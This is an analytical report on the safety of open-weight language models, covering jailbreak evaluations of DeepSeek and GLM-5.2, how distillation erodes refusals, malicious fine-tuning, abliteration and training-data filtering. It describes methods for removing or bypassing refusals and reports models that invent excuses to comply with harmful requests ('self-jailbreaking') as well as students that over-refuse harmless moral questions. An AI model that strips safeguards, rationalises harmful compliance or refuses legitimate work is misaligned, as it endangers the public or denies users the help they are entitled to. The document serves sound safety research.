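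Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, made a version of this argument against CAISI's 2025 evaluation. Hartford accused NIST of blurring the differences between DeepSeek's own service, weights run at home and weights run by a trusted third party. That complaint mainly concerns privacy, since only the first option sends a user's data to DeepSeek. But Hartford also argued that a comparison with models such as Llama and Mistral would have shown that open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones. Hartford makes "uncensored" models and so probably has little sympathy for safety tests, but that doesn't affect the point about layers.

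The criticism that NIST did not compare DeepSeek with other open models goes too far. NIST lists gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, among the four American models in the evaluation. But its announcement gives only a combined jailbreak result for the American reference models, so it does not show how gpt-oss did alone. The separate result for gpt-oss would be the most useful figure for settling Hartford's complaint.

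However, an attacker who self-hosts faces exactly the system that CAISI tested. DeepSeek itself acknowledged in a peer-reviewed *Nature* article that open-source models are particularly susceptible to jailbreaking, according to tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025).

Running the weights directly also makes the cause of a result clearer. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI found political censorship in DeepSeek's models while running them locally. No service filter was present, so the censorship appeared to be part of the models. By the same reasoning, weak refusals in a local test are likely to come from the model itself.

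For GLM-5.2, the reply is right about misuse, but the objection is right about training. For DeepSeek, the objection is weaker because it affects only the American side of the comparison. R1-0528 complied with nearly every malicious request under a common jailbreak, which a filter on a rival's service cannot explain. FAR.AI later attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, and the attacks still succeeded almost every time.

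CAISI could separate the effects of refusal training and filters by sending its 30 malicious requests to closed models with their filters off. It already had such versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests. If compliance stayed low, refusal training would explain most of the closed models' advantage. If it rose to GLM-5.2's level or above, the advantage would come from the filters.

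### Matching the system to the question

| Who the test is for | Question | System to test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone studying attackers who self-host | How much help can they get by prompting alone? | The downloaded weights without filters, at a precision attackers can afford |
| Someone studying attackers with an account | What gets past the whole service? | The public service with filters and account checks on |
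| A company buying a hosted model | Will it block misuse and still do the company's work? | The exact service, with the company's own system prompt |
| A company hosting its own model | Are its added protections good enough? | The copy it will run, with the filters it will use |
| A regulator judging an open release | What will everyone be able to use? | The weights due for publication, without filters |
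| A regulator judging a closed service | How much of the safety depends on filters? | The same model with filters on and off |

A company choosing a supplier is most at risk from relying on tests of someone else's configuration. CAISI's results for self-hosted GLM-5.2 could be too pessimistic for a company that buys access from a host with good filters, but those filters could also block work the company needs. After an attack on Hugging Face's systems, the hosted models it first tried blocked its forensic work, while the attacker had no usage policy to obey, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A security team should therefore test its own legitimate tasks as well as harmful requests, and repeat the test when the host changes its filters or the copy of the model it serves.

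A regulator usually needs test results from more than one configuration of a model. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI argues that companies should report results from before and after they add safety measures. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 70–75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge but complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests. FAR.AI judged that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled service, provided OpenAI kept the weights secure. The same scores would justify much less confidence in an open release, because anyone could then try to remove the refusals while keeping the knowledge.

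## How distillation changes what a model refuses

Developers usually use distillation to make a student model better at something, such as maths or coding, but they can weaken its refusals without meaning to. The student might also learn refusals from its teacher, or keep the ones it already had. The formulas for training students help explain why all these outcomes are possible.

### Two ways to copy a teacher

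A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The simplest kind of distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher's text. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer consisting of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*:

*L*(text) = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

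Here *q* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, *y*ₜ, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer, and Σₜ sums over every token in the answer. A token to which the student assigns probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.1 adds 2.3. Lowering the loss during training therefore makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's wording.

The other method is to match the teacher's probabilities:

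*L*(match) = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) × log [*p*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) / *q*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)]

The teacher's probability is *p*, and *v* runs through every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the sum over *v* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when teacher and student give every token the same probability. Suppose a teacher has a 70% chance of starting with a refusal and a 30% chance of starting to help. Imitation shows the student only the answer the teacher happened to write, while matching also shows it the 70/30 split. Matching requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, do not reveal them, so anyone copying these models has to work from their text.

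Both losses are computed only on the prompts in the training set. If the set consists of maths problems, a student that refuses to write malware has the same loss as one that agrees. Such training therefore neither teaches the student to refuse nor preserves any refusals it already had.

Those refusals can still change, because the same weights produce refusals and maths answers. Suppose the developer takes one small training step on a harmless prompt *x* with the answer *y*. For a refusal *r* of a harmful request *h*, the effect is approximately

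change in log *q*(*r* | *h*) ≈ η × *g*(*r*, *h*) · *g*(*y*, *x*)

where η is the size of the step. The gradient *g*(*r*, *h*) is a list showing how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of the refusal, and *g*(*y*, *x*) is the same list for the harmless answer. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the weight changes that favour the harmless answer also work against the refusal, the total is negative and the refusal becomes less likely. This could easily happen when thousands of training answers all begin by agreeing to help.

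The formula does not predict how large the effect will be, and a student model might also refuse too little for other reasons. Testing each possible cause requires a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The training data contain no refusals | Add some refusals and change nothing else |
| Training overwrites refusals the student already had | Test the same student before and after harmless training |
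| The student inherits its teacher's flaws | Train identical students on a sound teacher and a damaged one |
| The student is too small | Give students of different sizes the same training |
| The student never learned to refuse | Start from versions with and without refusal training |

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested three small open-weight models before and after distillation. All three could already refuse harmful requests, and each learned from a larger teacher in its own family. The students trained on a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to imitating the reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

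The team also varied the *prompt template*, the fixed text placed around each request. A chat template, unlike a plain one, has special markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Every test used the chat template, as a real chat service would. The table gives attack success rates on two public sets of harmful requests.

| Student | Test set | Before distillation | After, plain template | After, chat template |
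|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

This is good evidence of overwriting, because the students refused harmful requests before distillation and the training data were harmless. However, the effect did not always require a teacher. Training the students on the reference answers alone, with the chat template, raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, both slightly higher than with a teacher. Llama's HarmBench rate rose to only 22.5%, so in that case the teacher does seem to have worsened the loss of refusals.

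Budathoki and colleagues also ran tests in which teacher and student used different templates. Their results suggest that the combination of templates matters more than the student's template alone, though they conclude that the student's matters most. The Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. On HarmBench, Llama also lost far more with matching templates, even plain ones, than with mixed ones. Perhaps the student copies its teacher more closely when the templates match, so training changes it more.

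The plain template protected refusals better, but it was less effective at the training's purpose, which was to make the students' ordinary answers match the reference answers more closely.

When training overwrites a model's refusals, the model may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and help anyway. Yong and Bach found the second pattern in models that developers had trained to reason about maths or code. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's prompts, compared with 60–95% afterwards. A stricter test would give lower rates, because the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful was low, but the same cutoff was used before and after training. When asked directly, the retrained models still labelled 95–99% of the prompts as unsafe.

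Many of the models generated excuses for complying instead of refusing, such as that the user might be a security tester. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*. To test whether the excuses mattered, they replaced the sentence containing the excuse in each of 102 examples with a sentence that had none. They compared two signals inside the model, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. The excuses raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness signal by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed both by 0.2 or less.

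Self-jailbreaking accounts for only 20–60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so other causes explain much of the loss. It also occurs in models that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, which supplies no text to copy, so it isn't specific to distillation.

### Copying refusals from a safer teacher

A developer who wants to avoid this loss might try distilling the refusals too. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three small models on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. It then tested them on 3,150 prompts from a different set, with GPT-4o as the grader. On that set, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time.

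| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students did worse after learning from a safer teacher. Llama's change was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two students did worse again when the team repeated the training.

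The content of the replies seems to be part of the reason. A grader model classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, a group that included replies in which o1-mini discussed a controversial piece of history with care or steered a role-play towards safer ground. After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen were safer than at the start, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it had with the full set. The filtered set was little more than half the size of the original, so less training could explain some of the improvement.

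Zhang, Liu and colleagues say the most significant cause of the lost safety is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training erases older abilities. The students' scores on school-level maths problems fell by about five to eight percentage points. But they fell by a similar amount after the filtered training, which used only simple refusals, even though two of the students became safer. General forgetting therefore cannot explain the unsafe answers on its own.

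Gemma's rate of unsafe answers ended up about seven times that of its teacher, o1-mini, so the students did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes. The team suggests that distillation amplifies small flaws in a teacher, but the experiment did not test this separately.

Small size alone does not explain the problem either. When the team gave three larger students the same training, unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 for Qwen3 14B. All three are still far smaller than today's leading models, so the experiment does not show whether a very large student would have the same problem.

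A student model can also become less safe because it becomes more competent. Before training, 87% of Qwen3 8B's replies in Swahili made no sense or missed the point, and the grader counted these as invalid, not unsafe. Distillation improved the model's Swahili, although the training set contained none. Invalid replies fell and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. The rise in unsafe replies was therefore partly due to the model's improved ability to answer, which an evaluator who looked only at those replies would mistake for a loss of refusals.

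### What DeepSeek-R1's students started from

The student models DeepSeek distilled from R1 are a more realistic case because people use them. Zhou and colleagues compared R1-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek trained further to make it. The table gives the share of cases in which each model stayed safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 52.9% | 46.0% |
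| Cyberattack requests | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 17.9% | 25.4% |
| Prompt injection | 74.9% | 61.0% |

The fall on code-interpreter misuse is far too large to be chance on 500 test cases. The difference on cyberattack requests is less certain, because there were only 377 of them, and neither model was good at refusing them. Zhou and colleagues say that distillation made safety worse in all their tests, but the student resisted jailbreak prompts better than the original. In their separate comparison of reasoning and answers, the student's figure was 28.7%, also higher than Llama's. They observed that reasoning models sometimes detected a disguised danger in a prompt during their reasoning, which could explain the improvement.

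The effects were milder and more mixed in a Chinese-language test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom compared all six R1 students with ordinary chat versions of the Qwen and Llama models they are based on. They used CHiSafetyBench, whose refusal questions cover discrimination and what the benchmark calls violations of values, such as promoting violence, so the results provide little evidence about hacking.

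On average, the students refused 59.4% of the risky questions, compared with 60.7% for the ordinary versions. They gave responsible guidance in 50.7% of cases, compared with 55.6%. Although the students refused less often, they also gave fewer harmful answers (3.1%, compared with 5.6%).

Most of the drop in harmful answers came from models that had done badly before distillation. The 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's rate fell from 15.8% to 7.1%. Two larger Qwen models, which had given no harmful answers, rose to 1.3% and 0.9%. The published percentages fit a set of 463 questions, so those rises amount to six answers and four answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate on this test fell from 6.9% to 3.5% after distillation, although the model did worse on most of the English tests. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that Chinese examples in DeepSeek's training data helped the Llama students.

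These before-and-after comparisons have a serious problem. According to DeepSeek, only the 70B Llama student started from an instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The other five started from plain pre-trained models, which may have refused few requests to begin with. Comparing those five with the ordinary chat versions therefore shows how two ways of further training the same or a similar model differ, not how many refusals distillation removed.

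The same problem affects a broader study of four R1 students. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, report that safety scores on harmful requests averaged 80% for the ordinary versions and 20% for the students. The gap matters to anyone choosing between the two, but all four students started from plain models, so missing refusal training could account for much of it. Training the same student from both a plain and a refusal-trained version would test this, but none of the experiments did so. The single 70B pair remains the best evidence that distillation from R1 can weaken existing refusals.

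Kini and colleagues also found that distillation affects protections unevenly. When earlier examples in the prompt encouraged the model to reveal private details, the ordinary versions did so 96.5% of the time and the R1 students 49.7%. Average toxicity under neutral instructions was similar, at 17.7% for the ordinary versions and 20.3% for the students, but it fell by 16.9 points for the 7B Qwen student and rose by 11.5 for the 8B Llama student. Although the students refused too little in another area, they declined to answer 32.0% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary versions.

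The paper's headline chart makes the damage look more uniform than it is. It shows all six measures getting worse, but the safety result comes from the distilled models and the privacy result comes from models trained by another method. The distilled models improved on privacy in all three of the paper's test conditions.

### When the teacher is compromised

A student can also inherit a problem that isn't visible in its training data. Earlier research found that a student trained on a teacher's answers can pick up traits unrelated to the answers' content, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for refusals. They weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, to five degrees, then collected the teachers' answers to harmless prompts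 only. Each student started as an unmodified copy of its teacher and trained on these answers. A control student trained on an unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts.

The team measured how much of the damage reached the student with a transfer ratio:

τ = (*S*′ − *S*) / (*T*′ − *T*)

The ratio (*S*′ − *S*) / (*T*′ − *T*) measures how much of a teacher's damage carried over to its student, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. *T* and *T*′ are the attack success rates of the intact and damaged teachers, and *S* and *S*′ are the rates of the students trained on them. The most damaged Qwen teacher had a rate of 92% and its student had a rate of 60%, compared with 4% for the intact teacher and 6% for the control student. The ratio is therefore (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or about 0.61.

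Llama was harder to affect. A teacher with an attack success rate of 45% produced a student with a rate of 5%. The students became much less safe only when their teachers had lost almost all their refusals, and even then the ratio of student to teacher attack success rates was 0.25 to 0.32. Qwen's students became steadily less safe as the damage to their teachers increased. The tests used only 100 harmful prompts, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the largest increases are much larger than chance would explain.

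Harmless training alone barely affected the control students, so the teacher's condition caused most of the loss of refusals. König and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether disturbing the teacher in some unrelated way would have had a similar effect. This leaves some doubt about whether the students picked up the missing refusals specifically or reacted to slightly abnormal text.

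Harmless training hardly affected these control students, although it did a lot of damage in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment. The control students were learning from copies of themselves, so the answers were already close to what they would have written. They also had at most 1,000 examples, compared with about 15,000 in the other experiment. Both differences would limit how much the training could overwrite.

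Subliminal learning is a poor explanation for the refusal behavior of R1's Llama and Qwen students. Earlier work suggests that subliminal learning may not occur when teacher and student have fundamentally different base models, and R1 is built on neither Llama nor Qwen. The students could still have learned from weak or missing refusals in R1's text, which evaluators could look for if DeepSeek published the training data. Subliminal learning is a greater concern when a company distils a large model into a smaller one from the same family, because checking the training data for harmful content would not reveal the problem.

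### Adding refusals back

The clearest way to test whether missing refusal data makes a model unsafe is to add some and keep everything else the same. Yong and Bach retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 science and maths examples that had made an earlier version unsafe, adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse for helping before the refusal.

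This result is consistent with overwriting. The original Qwen model could refuse, and training without refusals weakened that ability. A few safety examples were enough to counter the effect, probably because the model could still tell which requests were harmful. A student that started from a plain pre-trained model might need many more of them.

R1's students can also learn to refuse without a safer teacher, using refusals that R1 itself writes when instructed. *RealSafe-R1* told R1 explicitly how to handle harmful requests, collected 15,000 examples of its reasoning, and trained its students on them. The students became better at refusing both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and they kept their reasoning ability. The paper attributes the preserved reasoning to the use of R1's own writing, which was similar to what the students already produced.

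Zhang, Lei and colleagues used about 50,000 examples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning problems. Across the six students, the refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The repaired students refused more often and gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary chat versions. Reasoning scores rose or fell by a few points, and the only consistent drop was in coding, by up to 4.1 points.

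The paper's introduction gives the rise in refusals for all seven R1 models as 18.39 points, but its results show an increase of 8.39 points, from 60.54% to 68.93%. The team did not test the repaired models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal. Still, safety data reduced harmful answers in all seven models, from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so their original weaknesses were not an unavoidable result of distillation or small size.

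### Do illicitly distilled models lack safeguards?

Anthropic's February 2026 post accuses developers of distilling Claude. It gives much more detailed evidence for its claims about how they used Claude than for its claims about what the resulting models are like.

The post attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It describes IP addresses, request records and shared payment methods that linked accounts to one another or to the developers, and says other companies saw some of the same activity. Outsiders cannot check these records, but they are the right kind of evidence for deciding who sent the requests. According to the post, the developers mostly wanted Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use.

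The post first states that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, then says more cautiously that they are "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. This claim is an inference, because the post gives no measurements to support it and doesn't compare a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them.

It makes sense that a student model may not inherit Claude's safeguards. A training set of successful coding answers contains few refusals for the student to copy, and the student cannot learn Claude's external filters. But any self-hosted model lacks those filters, whether or not it was distilled. A developer can also give a student its own refusal training, as the repairs to models distilled from R1 show.

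FAR.AI's later tests contradict the stronger version, at least for two of the three developers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro clearly had refusal training, since they refused almost every direct request, though simple jailbreaks defeated it. "Lack necessary safeguards" is therefore a fair description only if "necessary" means strong enough to withstand an attack. These results also don't show whether distillation caused the weakness, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of either model's training came from Claude.

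Some of the alleged activity would not fit the usual account of distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would let DeepSeek reward its own model's answers without copying Claude's text. It also says that DeepSeek collected Claude's suggestions for avoiding politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to add restrictions of its own choosing to its models.

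It is unclear whether any of the three developers answered the February post, but a later accusation did draw rebuttals. In July 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The dispute has been about whether copying occurred, so it does little to settle whether copying weakens safeguards.

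If Moonshot did copy Claude, the filters around Claude may have limited what Kimi K3 learned. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why K3 does better on general tests than on building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. This explanation is consistent with how distillation works, but it is the news outlet's speculation, and K3 could just be weaker at a difficult task. Even if the explanation is right, the filters would have limited K3's skill without making it more cautious.

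## How access to the weights weakens safeguards

Distillation can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and anyone who downloads the model can weaken them deliberately, because the weights that produce the refusals are in the downloaded file.

### What a holder of the weights can do

Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply with harmful requests, or edit the weights directly so that it stops refusing, a technique called *abliteration*. They can then run the altered model on their own machine, where nobody monitors it.

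Many attackers would not need to alter a model themselves, because they could find one that someone else has already altered. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), points out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it less capable, because refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, and further fine-tuning can remove this wrapper. A model without refusals also answers plain requests, so its user does not need jailbreaks, which sometimes produce vague replies.

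The developer cannot reverse any of this. It can publish corrected weights, but an attacker has no reason to download them. It can delete the original from a model-sharing site, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them on. UK AISI describes the loss of control as permanent. A developer who finds a serious flaw in an open-weight model after release can therefore do little more than warn people about it, so testing before release is much more important than for a closed model.

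As a released model ages, it becomes less useful to attackers because defenders fix the flaws it can find. But its safeguards have to hold against new attacks that nobody had anticipated, and better agent software can make the same weights more capable.

### Why prompt-only tests give a lower bound

CAISI attacked GLM-5.2 only through prompts and left its refusal training intact, so it calls the results a lower bound. An attacker who alters the weights could get a compliance rate anywhere from the measured rate to 100%.

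Bad safety scores are more informative than good ones for open-weight models, because users can retrain a model to refuse less. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, so altering its weights could raise that rate by six points at most. GLM-5.2's compliance rate is low and could rise much further. In OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, further training brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

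The more misuse a model's refusals prevent, the more prompt-only results understate what an attacker could do with the weights. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, so an attacker would gain nothing on those tasks by removing its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Prompt-only results are probably close to what a determined attacker would get for technical work with no stated purpose, but they could be far too low for openly criminal requests.

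Prompt-only tests are still useful for predicting what less determined users will manage to do. They also apply when a company hosts an open-weight model, because its customers have no access to the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it, using a method that Wallace and colleagues call *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker would have technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training tools on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, training one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

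The team trained the hacking version on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles that players solve by breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. The team reserved professional-level challenges for the final test. It also used five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish.

The extra training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3, a closed OpenAI model. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the team gave it hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses that label for abilities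 that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

Removing refusals could not raise scores on the hacking tests because the original model never refused them. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and practice at hacking did not fix them. On one set of questions about biological threats, however, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The method can evidently detect a large effect when there is one, which makes the small effect on hacking more believable.

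Every model scored 0% on the hacking ranges, so the test could not show how far any of them was from succeeding. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, so the experiment does not show whether gpt-oss gave attackers more than they could already download. On biology, OpenAI also compared it with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But OpenAI did not fine-tune those models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was.

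Wallace and colleagues list several things a real attacker might do better. Their training set contained no real, previously unknown security flaws. Their agents had a terminal and a browser but no way to divide a long task among several agents. An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

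OpenAI's result is good evidence that gpt-oss was weak at hacking in mid-2025, even after expensive retraining, but it does not apply to the open-weight models of late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, matches a leading closed model from June 2026 on simulated network attacks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A model at that level needs its own worst-case test, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include one.

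### Closed models with fine-tuning services

Some developers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it through a service, which gives those customers some of the same power as someone with the weights. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a report from FAR.AI, tested how much protection the developers' controls gave in practice.

The team fine-tuned R1-70B, the largest of the students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and three closed models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The closed models were the strongest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly all the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and none scored above 6% for harmful help. Afterwards, all four rarely refused and scored over 80%. The three companies' restrictions on training data did not prevent this.

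Retraining can damage a model in ways a grader misses, so the scores need careful interpretation. One version of R1-70B scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. Murphy and colleagues therefore highlighted a lower-scoring version whose replies they had read and found detailed. The requests also covered many kinds of harm, so the results are weak evidence of how good the altered models were at hacking.

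FAR.AI found that in early 2025, a customer with harmful aims could get much the same result from a closed model as from an open one. But the developers of the closed models could still filter replies, screen training data more strictly or stop offering fine-tuning, options that DeepSeek had given up. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped the attacks they used, though not necessarily more sophisticated ones. Because the companies may have changed their safeguards since then, the February 2025 figures are poor evidence about the fine-tuning services on sale now.

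### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If anyone with the weights can remove refusals, a developer might do better to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. The usual way is to filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which let harmless ones back in. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology knowledge.

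The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this retraining. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. One of these, *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Harmless training can weaken refusals in a similar way during distillation.

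That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined could train for far longer.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data and also trained the model to predict such text poorly. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn a measurable amount of it. The table shows how much retraining each method withstood in the two studies.

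| Safeguard | Subject and model size | Retraining withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | Hazardous biology, 6.9 billion parameters | At least 300 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents | Medicine, 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after training | Medicine, 1 billion parameters | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual tokens | Medicine, 1 billion parameters | 0.23 million tokens |
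| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | Medicine, 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens |

The first two rows differ largely because the studies defined failure differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi considered a safeguard to have failed once the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. A model can probably reach that level partly by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, before it has learned many facts.

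In Glarou and Jaggi's study, suppression did best. It withstood about 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest model. However, that retraining used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model saw in its original training. Suppression also only delayed the attacker, because when the team continued the attack for longer, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than the one trained with token filtering.

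It is hard to say which defence is best because research teams use different attacks and different measures of success. To make comparison easier, *TamperBench* (2026) runs nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. So far, independent checks have found weaknesses in the defences, as in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without those reductions. Removing a capability after a model has learned it is extremely hard, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The paper also cites research in which removing undesirable text made it harder to teach a model to refuse correctly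 on that subject. Filtering could therefore improve protection against retraining but weaken protection against misuse by ordinary users.

An alternative to deleting text from the training data is to confine unwanted knowledge to certain weights, which the developer can then remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this method on models with at most 254 million parameters, so its results don't show whether the method works on the much larger models that people use.

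### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Most of this research concerns biology or medicine, and results are likely to be worse for hacking. A developer can remove text about dangerous viruses and still have a good coding assistant, but removing everything that helps with hacking would also remove much of what a programmer needs to know about memory, networks and common mistakes. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses coding as its example of this trade-off, because coding skill is both commercially valuable and open to misuse.

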